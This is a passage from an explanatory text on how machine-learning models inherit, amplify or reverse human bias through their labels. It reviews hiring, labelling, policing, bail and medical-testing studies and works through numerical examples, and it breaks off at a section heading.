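Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. That is probably mostly right, but comparing the program's decisions with the selectors' can't show that both were equally biased. IEEE Spectrum describes the 1979 result as agreement on 90 to 95% of applicants. If so, the program and the selectors disagreed on 100 to 200 of 2,000 applicants, more than the 60 thought to have lost an interview. The program could have been noticeably harsher or milder towards women and minorities than the selectors were and still have agreed with them that often. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), Collier recalls Franglen replying "It used to be worse",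 which could refer to the human selectors or to an earlier version of the program.

St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Other schools may well have discriminated more, but their selectors left no program for an investigator to examine. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, because without it nobody could compare the racial makeup of applicants with that of admitted students.

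### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's experience shows how hard it is to find all the proxies. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes a team in Edinburgh that began building hiring models in 2014. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars.

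By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the specific terms it had found as neutral, but the models could still have found other ways to sort men from women. Among 50,000 terms, many weak clues can together reveal a person's sex even if no single one does.

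Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and some results looked almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin's report doesn't show whether Amazon's models inherited recruiters' prejudice, although people often cite the case as proof that they did. Dastin reports only that the models learned from patterns in ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and doesn't specify the label. Suppose the label was whether Amazon hired the person, and that it had hired 10% of male and 10% of female applicants with similar qualifications. The word "women's" would then have predicted nothing, however few women had applied, so a penalty would suggest that women had fared worse in the past. If the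 models instead scored how closely a résumé resembled those of past recruits, the scarcity of women would have been enough to make "women's" count against an applicant, even if Amazon had treated men and women alike.

### The question put to the labellers

Labels can also be systematically wrong when the labellers have no prejudice, because their answers depend on what they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. The meal policy, for instance, prohibited high sugar content.

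For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited people online to label them. One group answered only factual questions about whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a participant ticked any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. In each condition, twenty people labelled each item.

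The factual questions produced more violations than the other method under all four rules, although logically the two should give the same result. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It was often greatest where people disagreed about the facts, such as whether a dog was large.

Part of such a gap could come from small errors adding up. If people wrongly tick each of three absent features 10% of the time, 27% of harmless items will appear to break the rule. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Their greater knowledge of the setting doesn't fully explain the gap either. When Balagopalan and colleagues told a third set of participants that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school, that group's factual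 answers still differed from the judgements of those who applied the rule.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but saying that its owner has broken the rules could harm someone. This explanation is plausible, although the experiment didn't test motives.

Balagopalan and colleagues took models trained on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating as correct the judgements of people who had read the rule. The models differed in the same direction, with those trained on factual labels wrongly reporting violations more often in all four settings. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels at random or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data.

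In the equation for labels, the wording of the question adds the same constant to $b$ for everyone. This is a statistical bias, but it could also become a label bias between groups if one group's cases are more often borderline. For example, a dress code that prohibits "high skin exposure" might produce more borderline cases among girls than boys, and a model that labels every borderline case a violation would then penalise girls more. Companies that pay people to rate language models' answers need to take the same care over wording.

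The study used made-up rules and participants from a single online labour market, so the size of the gap may not carry over to courts or social media companies. Still, it suggests that an employer can't reliably avoid prejudice by asking people for "just the facts" and letting a computer apply the rule. The system may be stricter than any of the people who labelled its data.

### How 55% becomes 100%

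So far the model has reproduced the average bias of its labels. Bias amplification often arises in the next step, when the model turns a probability into a single answer.

Suppose labellers shown an ambiguous picture answer "yes" 55% of the time. A well-trained model will correctly estimate the probability of "yes" at 0.55. But if it must output the most likely label, it will answer "yes" to every such picture, turning a 55% tendency into 100%. This scores higher on accuracy, because always answering "yes" matches the labellers 55% of the time, while answering "yes" at random on 55% of the pictures would match them only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ of the time. Reporting the estimated probability instead of a single label would avoid this amplification.

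The effect depends on how close a case is to the dividing line. Take the essay examiners again, with a pass mark of 60 and a model that predicts each pupil's true mark minus the group's 4-point deduction. These are the chances of a pass:

| True mark | Examiners, marked-down group | Examiners, others | Model, marked-down group | Model, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
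| 70 | 77% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

For an essay worth 62, the model widens the gap in pass rates from 20 percentage points to 100. For an essay worth 70, it removes the gap, because a 4-point difference isn't enough to fail the essay without the noise. If true marks in both groups average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the overall gap in pass rates is about 12 points under the examiners and 16 under the model.

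Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse a case in which a small increase in human prejudice takes a model from removing the bias completely to amplifying it severely. Suppose 80% of the well-qualified applicants in every group would succeed, but prejudiced assessors record some of one group's successes as failures. If they mislabel 35% of the successes, 52% of the group's well-qualified applicants still have a positive label ($0.8 \times 0.65$). The classifier with the fewest errors on these data accepts all well-qualified applicants from both groups, so the prejudice does not affect its decisions. If the assessors mislabel 40%, the share falls to 48%, and the classifier with the fewest errors rejects everyone in the group. The model must be able to tell the groups apart for this to happen, but Blum and Stangl note that it can do so without a column for group membership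 if the data are rich enough.

### Sad faces and the people who used the model

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured bias in human labels, in a network trained on those labels, and in people who then used the network. First, 50 participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with half a second per array, and judged whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

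The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of each kind. It classified 65% of them as more sad. To find out why, they trained the same network on three other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
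| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

Bias is measured as the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50. The last three sets of labels were equally biased, but the noisier they were, the more the network amplified the bias. With random labels, the bias towards "more sad" was the only pattern to learn, and the network gave that answer every time. Like Goldberg's formulas, the network trained on participants' answers was slightly more accurate than the participants, but it was about five times as biased.

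The participants' bias also mostly faded after the first block of trials. They chose "more sad" 57% of the time in that block and 52% in the later ones. Training on all the answers together gave the network a fixed bias, even though the participants' own bias was shrinking.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, "more sad" rose to 56.3% of their first answers on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they had picked up its tendency and were not just copying it.

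This did not happen when people learned from other people. Participants who studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A further group who saw those participants' answers showed no significant increase either. People changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with another person. The network still influenced people when the researchers presented it as a human, but less strongly, so both its answers and the belief that they came from a network seem to have mattered.

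Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first. The task was also quick and artificial, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In a separate experiment, they tested a more familiar social bias by asking participants which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. After participants viewed pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, the rate at which they chose White men rose from 32% to 38%. It did not rise in a control group that viewed abstract patterns.

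Algorithms can also improve people's judgement. When participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, practice with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a similar amount relative to where they started, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

### When amplification occurs

Bias amplification can also occur when the labels are correct, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided the categories in standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. This let them control how strongly group and class were correlated. For example, they might invert 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.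 A network can then use inversion as a clue to an image's class, even though inversion does not cause the image to belong to that class.

To measure amplification, they compared the predictions with the labels for each group $a$ and class $t$:

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\text{predicted class} = t \mid a) - P(\text{actual class} = t \mid a)$$

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, measure how much a network exaggerates patterns in its data. For each combination of group and label, they compare how often the network predicts the label with how often it occurs in the data. They count the difference as positive if the network exaggerates the pattern and negative if it weakens it, then average over all combinations. If 80% of inverted images are negative and the network calls 86% of them negative, with a matching error for the other images, the amplification is 0.06. They criticise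 a 2017 measure for conflating different types of amplification and for ignoring differences in how common the groups are. They also advise developers to report confidence intervals, because a model's fairness can vary between training runs.

Hall and colleagues found no amplification when group and class were unrelated. When the two were correlated but did not match perfectly, the networks consistently amplified the correlation, generally more so as it became stronger. Apart from the strength of the correlation, the most important factor seems to be whether the group is easier to recognise than the class. The networks learned to detect inversion early in training and relied on it heavily. Amplification then fell as they learned to recognise the objects, before rising slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the type of object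 defined the group, the early predictions were less biased than the data.

They confirmed this by overlaying two pictures, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. The network weakened the pattern in the data when the class picture was clearer, and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer. This fits the experiment with faces, where noisy labels made the right answer hard to learn and left the general lean towards "more sad" as one of the easiest patterns to pick up. For the same reason, an essay-marking model with poor information about the essays would probably rely more on a pupil's postcode.

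Both small and very large networks amplified the pattern. Small networks could learn little except the easy clue, while very large ones could use both the clue and the object to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very little data, presumably because the networks then failed to learn the pattern at all. The settings that minimised amplification differed slightly from those that maximised accuracy. The experiments used small images with two classes and two artificial groups, so the exact settings are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

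"Amplification" can also refer to gaps in accuracy. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) call bias amplified when the gap in error between two groups is larger under one shared model than under separate models for each group. Their mathematical analysis of simple models shows that this can happen even when the groups are the same size. They also find that there may be an optimal training length and an optimal penalty on large weights for avoiding it. This is compatible with Hall and colleagues' results, in which stopping very early was harmful when the group was easy to recognise, but training to the end was not ideal either.

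Hall and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check amplification as well as accuracy when they choose a model's size and training time. This requires knowing which group each test case belongs to, information that many developers avoid collecting. Even without amplification, a model still has all the bias of its labels, so an essay-marking model would go on taking 4 points off the same pupils unless somebody corrected the marks it learned from.

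## When biased decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

When a manager rejects an applicant, there is no record of how well that person would have done the job, whereas an examiner who marks down a group's essays still gives every essay a mark. If the manager rejects women more readily than men, the personnel records can be accurate about everyone in them and still be misleading about who would succeed. What a model learns from these records depends on which label its developer chooses, and some labels lead the model to favour the people the manager was prejudiced against.

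### Outcomes that nobody observes

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines who gets one. An employer learns how productive people are only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A college sees grades only for the students it admitted. Police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying drugs only if they search them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail has the same problem. Courts want risk models to predict who will miss a court date or commit another crime, but nobody can observe this for defendants whom a judge kept in jail.

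*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between hidden labels and labels that never exist. A pedestrian whom nobody searched either was or wasn't carrying drugs, and a search would have shown which. A rejected loan applicant has no repayment record, so researchers can only estimate whether the applicant would have repaid. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose recovery nobody observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' guesses for the rest.

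Selection does little damage if it depends only on recorded features, as with the school that sent in records only for pupils above a certain mid-year mark. But managers also choose people based on interviews, which the data don't record. Of two applicants with identical résumés, the one who got the job probably interviewed better and will probably do better at work. The relationship between résumé and success therefore differs between the people hired and the full set of applicants, which is a relationship shift.

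### A manager who knows more than the records

Suppose a manager interviews many applicants with identical résumés. Each applicant has a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 of succeeding in the job. These four values are equally common within each sex, so men and women both average 0.5. The manager can tell each applicant's probability from the interview but doesn't write it down. The manager is prejudiced against women, and hires men whose probability is at least 0.4 but only women whose probability is at least 0.6.

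The company then trains a model on the records, which include each applicant's résumé and sex, the hiring decision and, for those hired, whether they succeeded. It could choose any of three labels:

- Success, using only the people hired. The men hired had probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the model predicts 0.6 for men. The women hired had 0.6 and 0.8, so it predicts 0.7 for women.
- The hiring decision, using all applicants. The manager hired three-quarters of the men and half of the women, so the model predicts 0.75 for men and 0.5 for women.
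- Success, using all applicants and counting those rejected as failures. The model predicts 0.45 for men, which is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 added up and divided by four, and 0.35 for women.

A model trained on the success of the people hired therefore favours women, and a model trained on either of the other labels favours men. The table gives the predictions for women as the manager becomes stricter with them:

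| Manager hires women from | Success among women hired | Hiring decision | Success, rejected women counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

As prejudice grows, predictions of success among the women hired rise, which is bias reversal. The other predictions fall, which is bias inheritance.

The reversal is an error that happens to help women. The predictions overestimate women's chance of success by 0.2 and men's by 0.1. If the company hired everyone with a prediction of at least 0.65, it would hire every woman with this résumé and none of the men, although the two groups are equally good on average.

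### Why the label determines the direction

Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern holds generally. In their model, the decision-maker knows a person's group, recorded features $x$, and some unrecorded information. Let $q$ be the person's probability of success given all of this. The decision-maker applies a cutoff of $c$ to most people and $c + \tau$ to the disfavoured group, where $\tau$ measures prejudice. In the example, $c$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.2. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The manager judges women's chances correctly but acts as if hiring them cost more.

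Write $h = 1$ if the manager hires a person and $y = 1$ if the person succeeds. For women with features $x$, models trained on the three labels learn

$$\begin{aligned}
E[y \mid x, h=1] &= E[q \mid x,\ q \ge c+\tau] \\
E[h \mid x] &= P(q \ge c+\tau \mid x) \\
E[yh \mid x] &= E[q \mid x,\ q \ge c+\tau]\; P(q \ge c+\tau \mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is an average over everyone above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes the people with the lowest values of $q$, so the average can only rise or stay the same. The middle line is the share of people above the cutoff, which can only fall or stay the same. The bottom line is the product of the two, as in $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. It can't rise either, because a higher cutoff removes successes from the total and adds none. The predictions for men don't change with $\tau$, as long as the model can use sex as a feature.

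The result depends on the manager having private information. Without it, the manager would have to treat all women with the same résumé alike. Any women hired would then be typical of the applicants, and the model would predict 0.5 no matter how prejudiced the manager was.

Rambachan and Roth present their theorems using police searches, where prejudice lowers the cutoff because being searched is a harm. Suppose officers search white pedestrians whose chance of carrying drugs or weapons is at least 0.6 and Black pedestrians whose chance is at least 0.4. With the same four probabilities as before, 70% of searches of white people and 60% of searches of Black people find something. A model trained on what searches found would rate Black pedestrians as less risky, while a model trained on whom officers chose to search would rate them as riskier. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*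 (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to bail. If judges set a lower maximum risk for releasing Black defendants than white ones, the Black defendants they release will be safer on average, and a model can learn this difference.

Favouring a group can also lower a model's predictions for it. If the manager hired every woman with the résumé to raise the number of women, the model would predict 0.5 for women and 0.6 for men. Rambachan and Roth note that a model trained on the results of affirmative action could in this way disadvantage the group the policy favoured.

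Deleting the group variable has less predictable effects. If equal numbers of men and women applied and nothing else in the records was related to sex, the model trained on successful hires would predict 0.64 for everyone. If sex could be inferred perfectly from the remaining features, the predictions would go back to 0.6 and 0.7. Rambachan and Roth show that between these extremes, more prejudice can move the gap in either direction. For instance, if police bias mainly brought in extra searches of Black people whose recorded features are more typical of white people, it would change the predictions for white people more than those for Black people.

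A company might still prefer a model that inherits prejudice. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared the profits a firm would earn by screening applicants from a disadvantaged group using either a model of success among past hires or a model of past hiring decisions. The model of success is more profitable below a certain level of prejudice, and the model of hiring decisions is more profitable above it. The table suggests why. If the manager hires every woman, the model of success is exactly right. If the manager hires only the very best, it predicts 0.8 for women whose average is 0.5, and a company that relied on it would hire many who fail. Jin's result covers one firm without competitors, but it means that pursuing profit alone won't always lead a firm to the model that reverses prejudice.

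### A simulation with stop-and-frisk data

New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme allowed police to stop and search people in the street. Rambachan and Roth used its public records for 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches, to simulate police forces with different amounts of bias. They kept only stops that led to a search, because the others have no recorded outcome, and only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. They then split these searches at random into two parts.

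They trained a model on one part of the data to estimate the chance that a search would find contraband. Its features were the person's age, sex, build and race, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a "suspicious object". In the other part, they treated searches whose estimated chance fell below a cutoff as if they had never happened. Setting a lower cutoff for Black people than for white people made the simulated police more biased. They always kept half of the searches, but the share of these that were of Black people varied from 80% to 95%.

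At each level of bias, the researchers trained new models on the three labels. This time they left out the officers' stated reasons, to represent information that only the officer has. They then counted the Black people in the riskier half of each model's predictions. As bias increased, the model trained on what the remaining searches found put fewer Black people in that half. The model trained on the decision to search put more there, as did the model trained on the label that counted everyone unsearched as carrying nothing.

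The simulation shows that the effect can appear with a limited sample, real features and a standard statistical method. It is much weaker evidence of how real officers behave, because the simulated officers follow a cutoff exactly as the theory assumes. In every case, a real officer had also already decided to search, so the simulation adds bias to any already in the data.

### What the theorems require

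The theorems assume that outcomes are recorded without prejudice. Suppose the manager also decides which employees count as successful, and records some of the women's successes as failures. If this happens to more than one in seven successful women, the prediction for women falls below the men's 0.6 and the reversal disappears. Rambachan and Roth give a similar example from policing, where officers might plant evidence on Black people or ignore evidence against white people. A model trained on performance reviews could therefore reverse the prejudice in hiring but inherit the prejudice in the reviews, and the net effect would depend on which was stronger.

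The decision-maker also has to be well informed about both groups. If the manager learns from men's interviews but not from women's, and so hires half of the women at random, the women hired will succeed 50% of the time. The model then predicts 0.5 for women and 0.6 for men, and hiring fewer women at random would not change this. The main theorem still holds with some kinds of random error in the decisions, but Rambachan and Roth accept that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

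They also assume that the developer doesn't correct for selection. A perfect correction would predict 0.5 for both sexes, removing both the error and the reversal. The records alone aren't enough to make this correction. The manager hired half of the women and 70% of those succeeded, so the true rate for all women could be from 0.35, if all the rejected women would have failed, to 0.85, if they would all have succeeded. For men the range is 0.45 to 0.7. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers about what an algorithm could achieve when a judge knows more than the records contain.

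In their theorems, Rambachan and Roth describe how predictions change as prejudice grows, but they take no position on whether the predictions are fair at any given level of prejudice. If a model's predictions would disadvantage a group even with unprejudiced decision-makers, bias reversal might offset only part of that disadvantage.

### Equal error rates in unequal records

A developer might try to make a model fair by equalizing its error rates across groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that this can fail when the developer measures those rates on records that biased decisions selected.

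Suppose a bank has an accurate credit score from 0 to 100, and that among both men and women, the applicants who would repay a loan have scores spread evenly over the whole range. The bank used to lend to men with scores above 20 and to women with scores above 50. It now wants a rule that approves 80% of good borrowers of each sex. Among the men in its records who repaid, 80% have scores above 36, and among the women, 80% have scores above 60. But when the bank applies these cutoffs to all applicants, it approves 64% of the men who would repay and only 40% of the women. The rule looks fair in the records because they leave out the women with lower scores.

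Kallus and Zhou found a similar effect in the stop-and-frisk data. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the records. To estimate its effect across the city, they reweighted the stops to match each police precinct's population by race. Among innocent people, the model would then target 11% of white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. The estimate assumes that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else in their other features, which seems optimistic.

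This doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth, whose theorems concern how predictions change when the decision-maker has private information. In the bank example, the scores are correct, and the harm comes from using incomplete records to choose a separate cutoff for each group. Trying to make a model fair can therefore bring back a bias that its predictions didn't have.

### Real bail decisions in New York

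To find out whether reversal matters in practice, researchers need to know how the people without labels would have behaved. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimated this for bail in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. If one judge released everyone, researchers could observe how all of that judge's defendants behaved, and because of the random assignment, the results would apply to other judges' defendants too. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated the trend among judges with high release rates to a rate of 100%.

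A study of 595,186 cases and 268 judges evaluated a model trained on the defendants whom judges had released. The model predicted, without using race, whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. When the cutoff was set to release 73% of defendants, the actual rate in the city studied, the model recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

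*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) examines the cause of the racial gap in a similar model's risk scores. Correcting the model for selection reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the gap, which came from the model's features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, perhaps because of past bias by police and prosecutors. A model that counts convictions as a sign of risk will then give Black defendants higher scores.

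The theorems don't rule this out, since they compare more prejudiced judges with less prejudiced ones and assume that the model can use race. But any reversal in New York was evidently too weak to prevent discrimination against Black defendants. The true gap might be even larger than the estimate, because the outcome includes new arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some Black defendants were less risky than the white defendants whom the researchers treated as equally risky.

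### Untested patients counted as healthy

Medical records often contain labels that pass human bias on to models. A diagnosis may require a laboratory test, and researchers who train models commonly give tested patients their true diagnosis and label everyone else healthy, just as the hiring model counts rejected applicants as failures. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this disparate censorship when doctors test some groups less readily than others.

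Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms have heart disease, and that doctors test 80% of the men but only 50% of the women. If doctors choose whom to test at random within each sex, the records show heart disease in 16% of the men and 10% of the women. A model trained on these records would rate women as less at risk than men. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to test, women would get even fewer tests. Chang and Wiens cite evidence that doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease and underdiagnose it in them.

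Training only on tested patients would give 20% for both sexes in this example. In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, and one group was half as likely to be ill but twice as likely to be tested, this approach had a typical AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were treated as healthy. The comparison favors the tested-only model because the simulated doctors had no information about who was ill beyond what was in the records. Real doctors presumably test patients who look sicker than their records suggest. A model trained only on tested patients would then overestimate risk, especially for the group that doctors are least inclined to test, which would be another case of bias reversal.

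Chang and Wiens also used real hospital records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some definitions of sepsis require a blood culture, so patients who never had this test don't count as having sepsis. About 90% of the 5,301 patients had been tested, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing policies. A model trained on all the true labels reached an AUC of only 0.633. Under one set of policies, a model trained on the incomplete labels of just one racial group had an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than chance. Training only on tested patients was also less accurate than using their proposed method for correcting the labels. Doctors tend to test patients who show particular symptoms, so a model trained only on tested patients has few examples of anyone else.

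### When predictions decide what is recorded next

So far, humans have made the decisions that created the records. Once a model takes over, its predictions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation. Suppose the company replaces its prejudiced manager with the model that predicts 0.6 for men and 0.7 for women, and hires everyone who scores at least 0.65. It hires every woman with the résumé, and half of them succeed. When the company retrains the model on these new employees, the prediction for women falls to 0.5, so the reversal lasts only one round. The company hired no men, so it has no new data about them. Retraining tends to correct overestimates in this way, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because the people it affects never get the chance to disprove it.

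Predictive policing can go wrong in a different way, because the software usually predicts how many crimes will be recorded in each place. If officers never visit a street, the crimes they would have discovered there count as zero, much like the successes rejected applicants would have had. This helps explain why police data can produce reversal in a model that predicts what searches find, but inheritance in a model that predicts where crime occurs.

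*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compares estimated drug use in Oakland, California, with police records of drug arrests. Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population matching the city's residents, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. Recorded drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other places.

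They then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. For each day of 2011, the algorithm used past recorded crimes to choose areas for extra policing. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would increase the crimes recorded in a targeted area by 20%, and added these crimes to the data used for later days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

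The study didn't test the software as police used it. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of the company's predictions, and PredPol did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys measure it independently. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum answered that most drug use takes place indoors, and that the feedback would occur even if the map were wrong. That is true if more patrols lead to more recorded crime, but the 20% figure was not an estimate from Oakland.

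*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback with a simple mathematical model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball from an urn, visits A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent past records, and an area with more records gets more visits.

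If crime is equally common in both areas, the urn never learns this. Starting with one ball of each colour, it settles on a split that depends entirely on luck, with every split equally likely. Now let the chance of discovering a crime on a visit be $\lambda_A = 0.10$ in A and $\lambda_B = 0.11$ in B. If a share $p$ of the balls is black, the expected ratio of new records from B to new records from A is

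$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}$$

Accurate records would have a B-to-A ratio of 1.1. But the officer's visits already follow the existing ratio, $p/(1-p)$, so new records arrive at 1.1 times that ratio. When B has twice as many records as A, for example, new ones arrive at 2.2 to 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B, even though its crime rate is only slightly higher.

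This can take a very long time. If both areas start with equal numbers of records and new ones arrive at the expected rates, B's records have to grow about 2,000-fold before B has twice as many as A. The process is faster when old records drop out, as they do in PredPol's algorithm. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates for the two parts of Oakland that had the most recorded drug crime. With accurate records, 56.7% of patrols would have gone to the busier area. When each ball in the simulated urns had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, that area's share of patrols moved towards 100% over 1,000 days.

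Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report at the true rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B 53.6% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. The reports therefore prevent runaway feedback but leave a small error. However, reporting also varies with residents' trust in the police, and more patrols in an area may change how much people report.

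Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often they visit it. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the police would drop 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B before updating the software. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the records, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept patrols close to the correct shares on average, though individual runs varied a good deal. The method corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they stop more people per visit in one neighbourhood, the filtered records will still show more crime there.

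## Inconsistent decision-makers and tests of models trained on their records

If a prejudiced recruiter rejected every applicant from some group, the company's records would not show how those applicants perform. Most recruiters are less consistent. A recruiter in an unusually good mood may interview someone they would normally turn away, and the company finds out how that person does. Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, argues that these accidents work like small experiments, and that a model trained on the results can correct the recruiters' prejudice.

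### Accidents as experiments

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, imagines a recruiter who must choose between two types of applicant for one interview. Suppose that applicants from a little-known college would pass 60% of interviews ($p_1 = 0.6$) and applicants from a famous university 40% ($p_0 = 0.4$). The recruiter earns a reward $r$ for picking someone who passes, but also gets a private satisfaction $b$ from picking the famous university, which measures the recruiter's prejudice. On any given day something irrelevant, such as the weather or a sports result, adds a random push $\eta$ towards or away from the little-known college. The recruiter picks the applicant from the little-known college if

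$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

Let $q$ be the chance that this happens. Cowgill assumes $q$ is at most one half, so the recruiter picks the better applicant no more than half the time.

The company records who passed and counts everyone else as a failure, including people who never had an interview. A model trained on these records learns a pass rate of $q p_1$ for the little-known college and $(1-q) p_0$ for the famous university. It therefore picks the better applicant only if

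$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

which is 40% in this example. The table gives the results for 1,000 pairs of applicants.

| Recruiter picks the little-known college | Recorded passes, little-known college | Recorded passes, famous university | Total passes with the recruiter | Total passes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 30% | 180 | 280 | 460 | 400 |
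| 45% | 270 | 220 | 490 | 600 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 500 | 600 |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the model copies the recruiter's decisions exactly. At 30%, the model is worse than the recruiter, because the recruiter's lapses gave 300 of the better applicants an interview and the model gives them none. This is called bias amplification. At 45%, the model picks the better applicant every time. As in Blum and Stangl's example of prejudiced assessors, a small change in the data moves the model from one extreme to the other.

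Noise has no such benefit when the recruiter isn't prejudiced. If an unprejudiced recruiter picked the better applicant 80% of the time, 560 would pass, and the model would raise this to 600 just by being consistent.

### How much noise is enough

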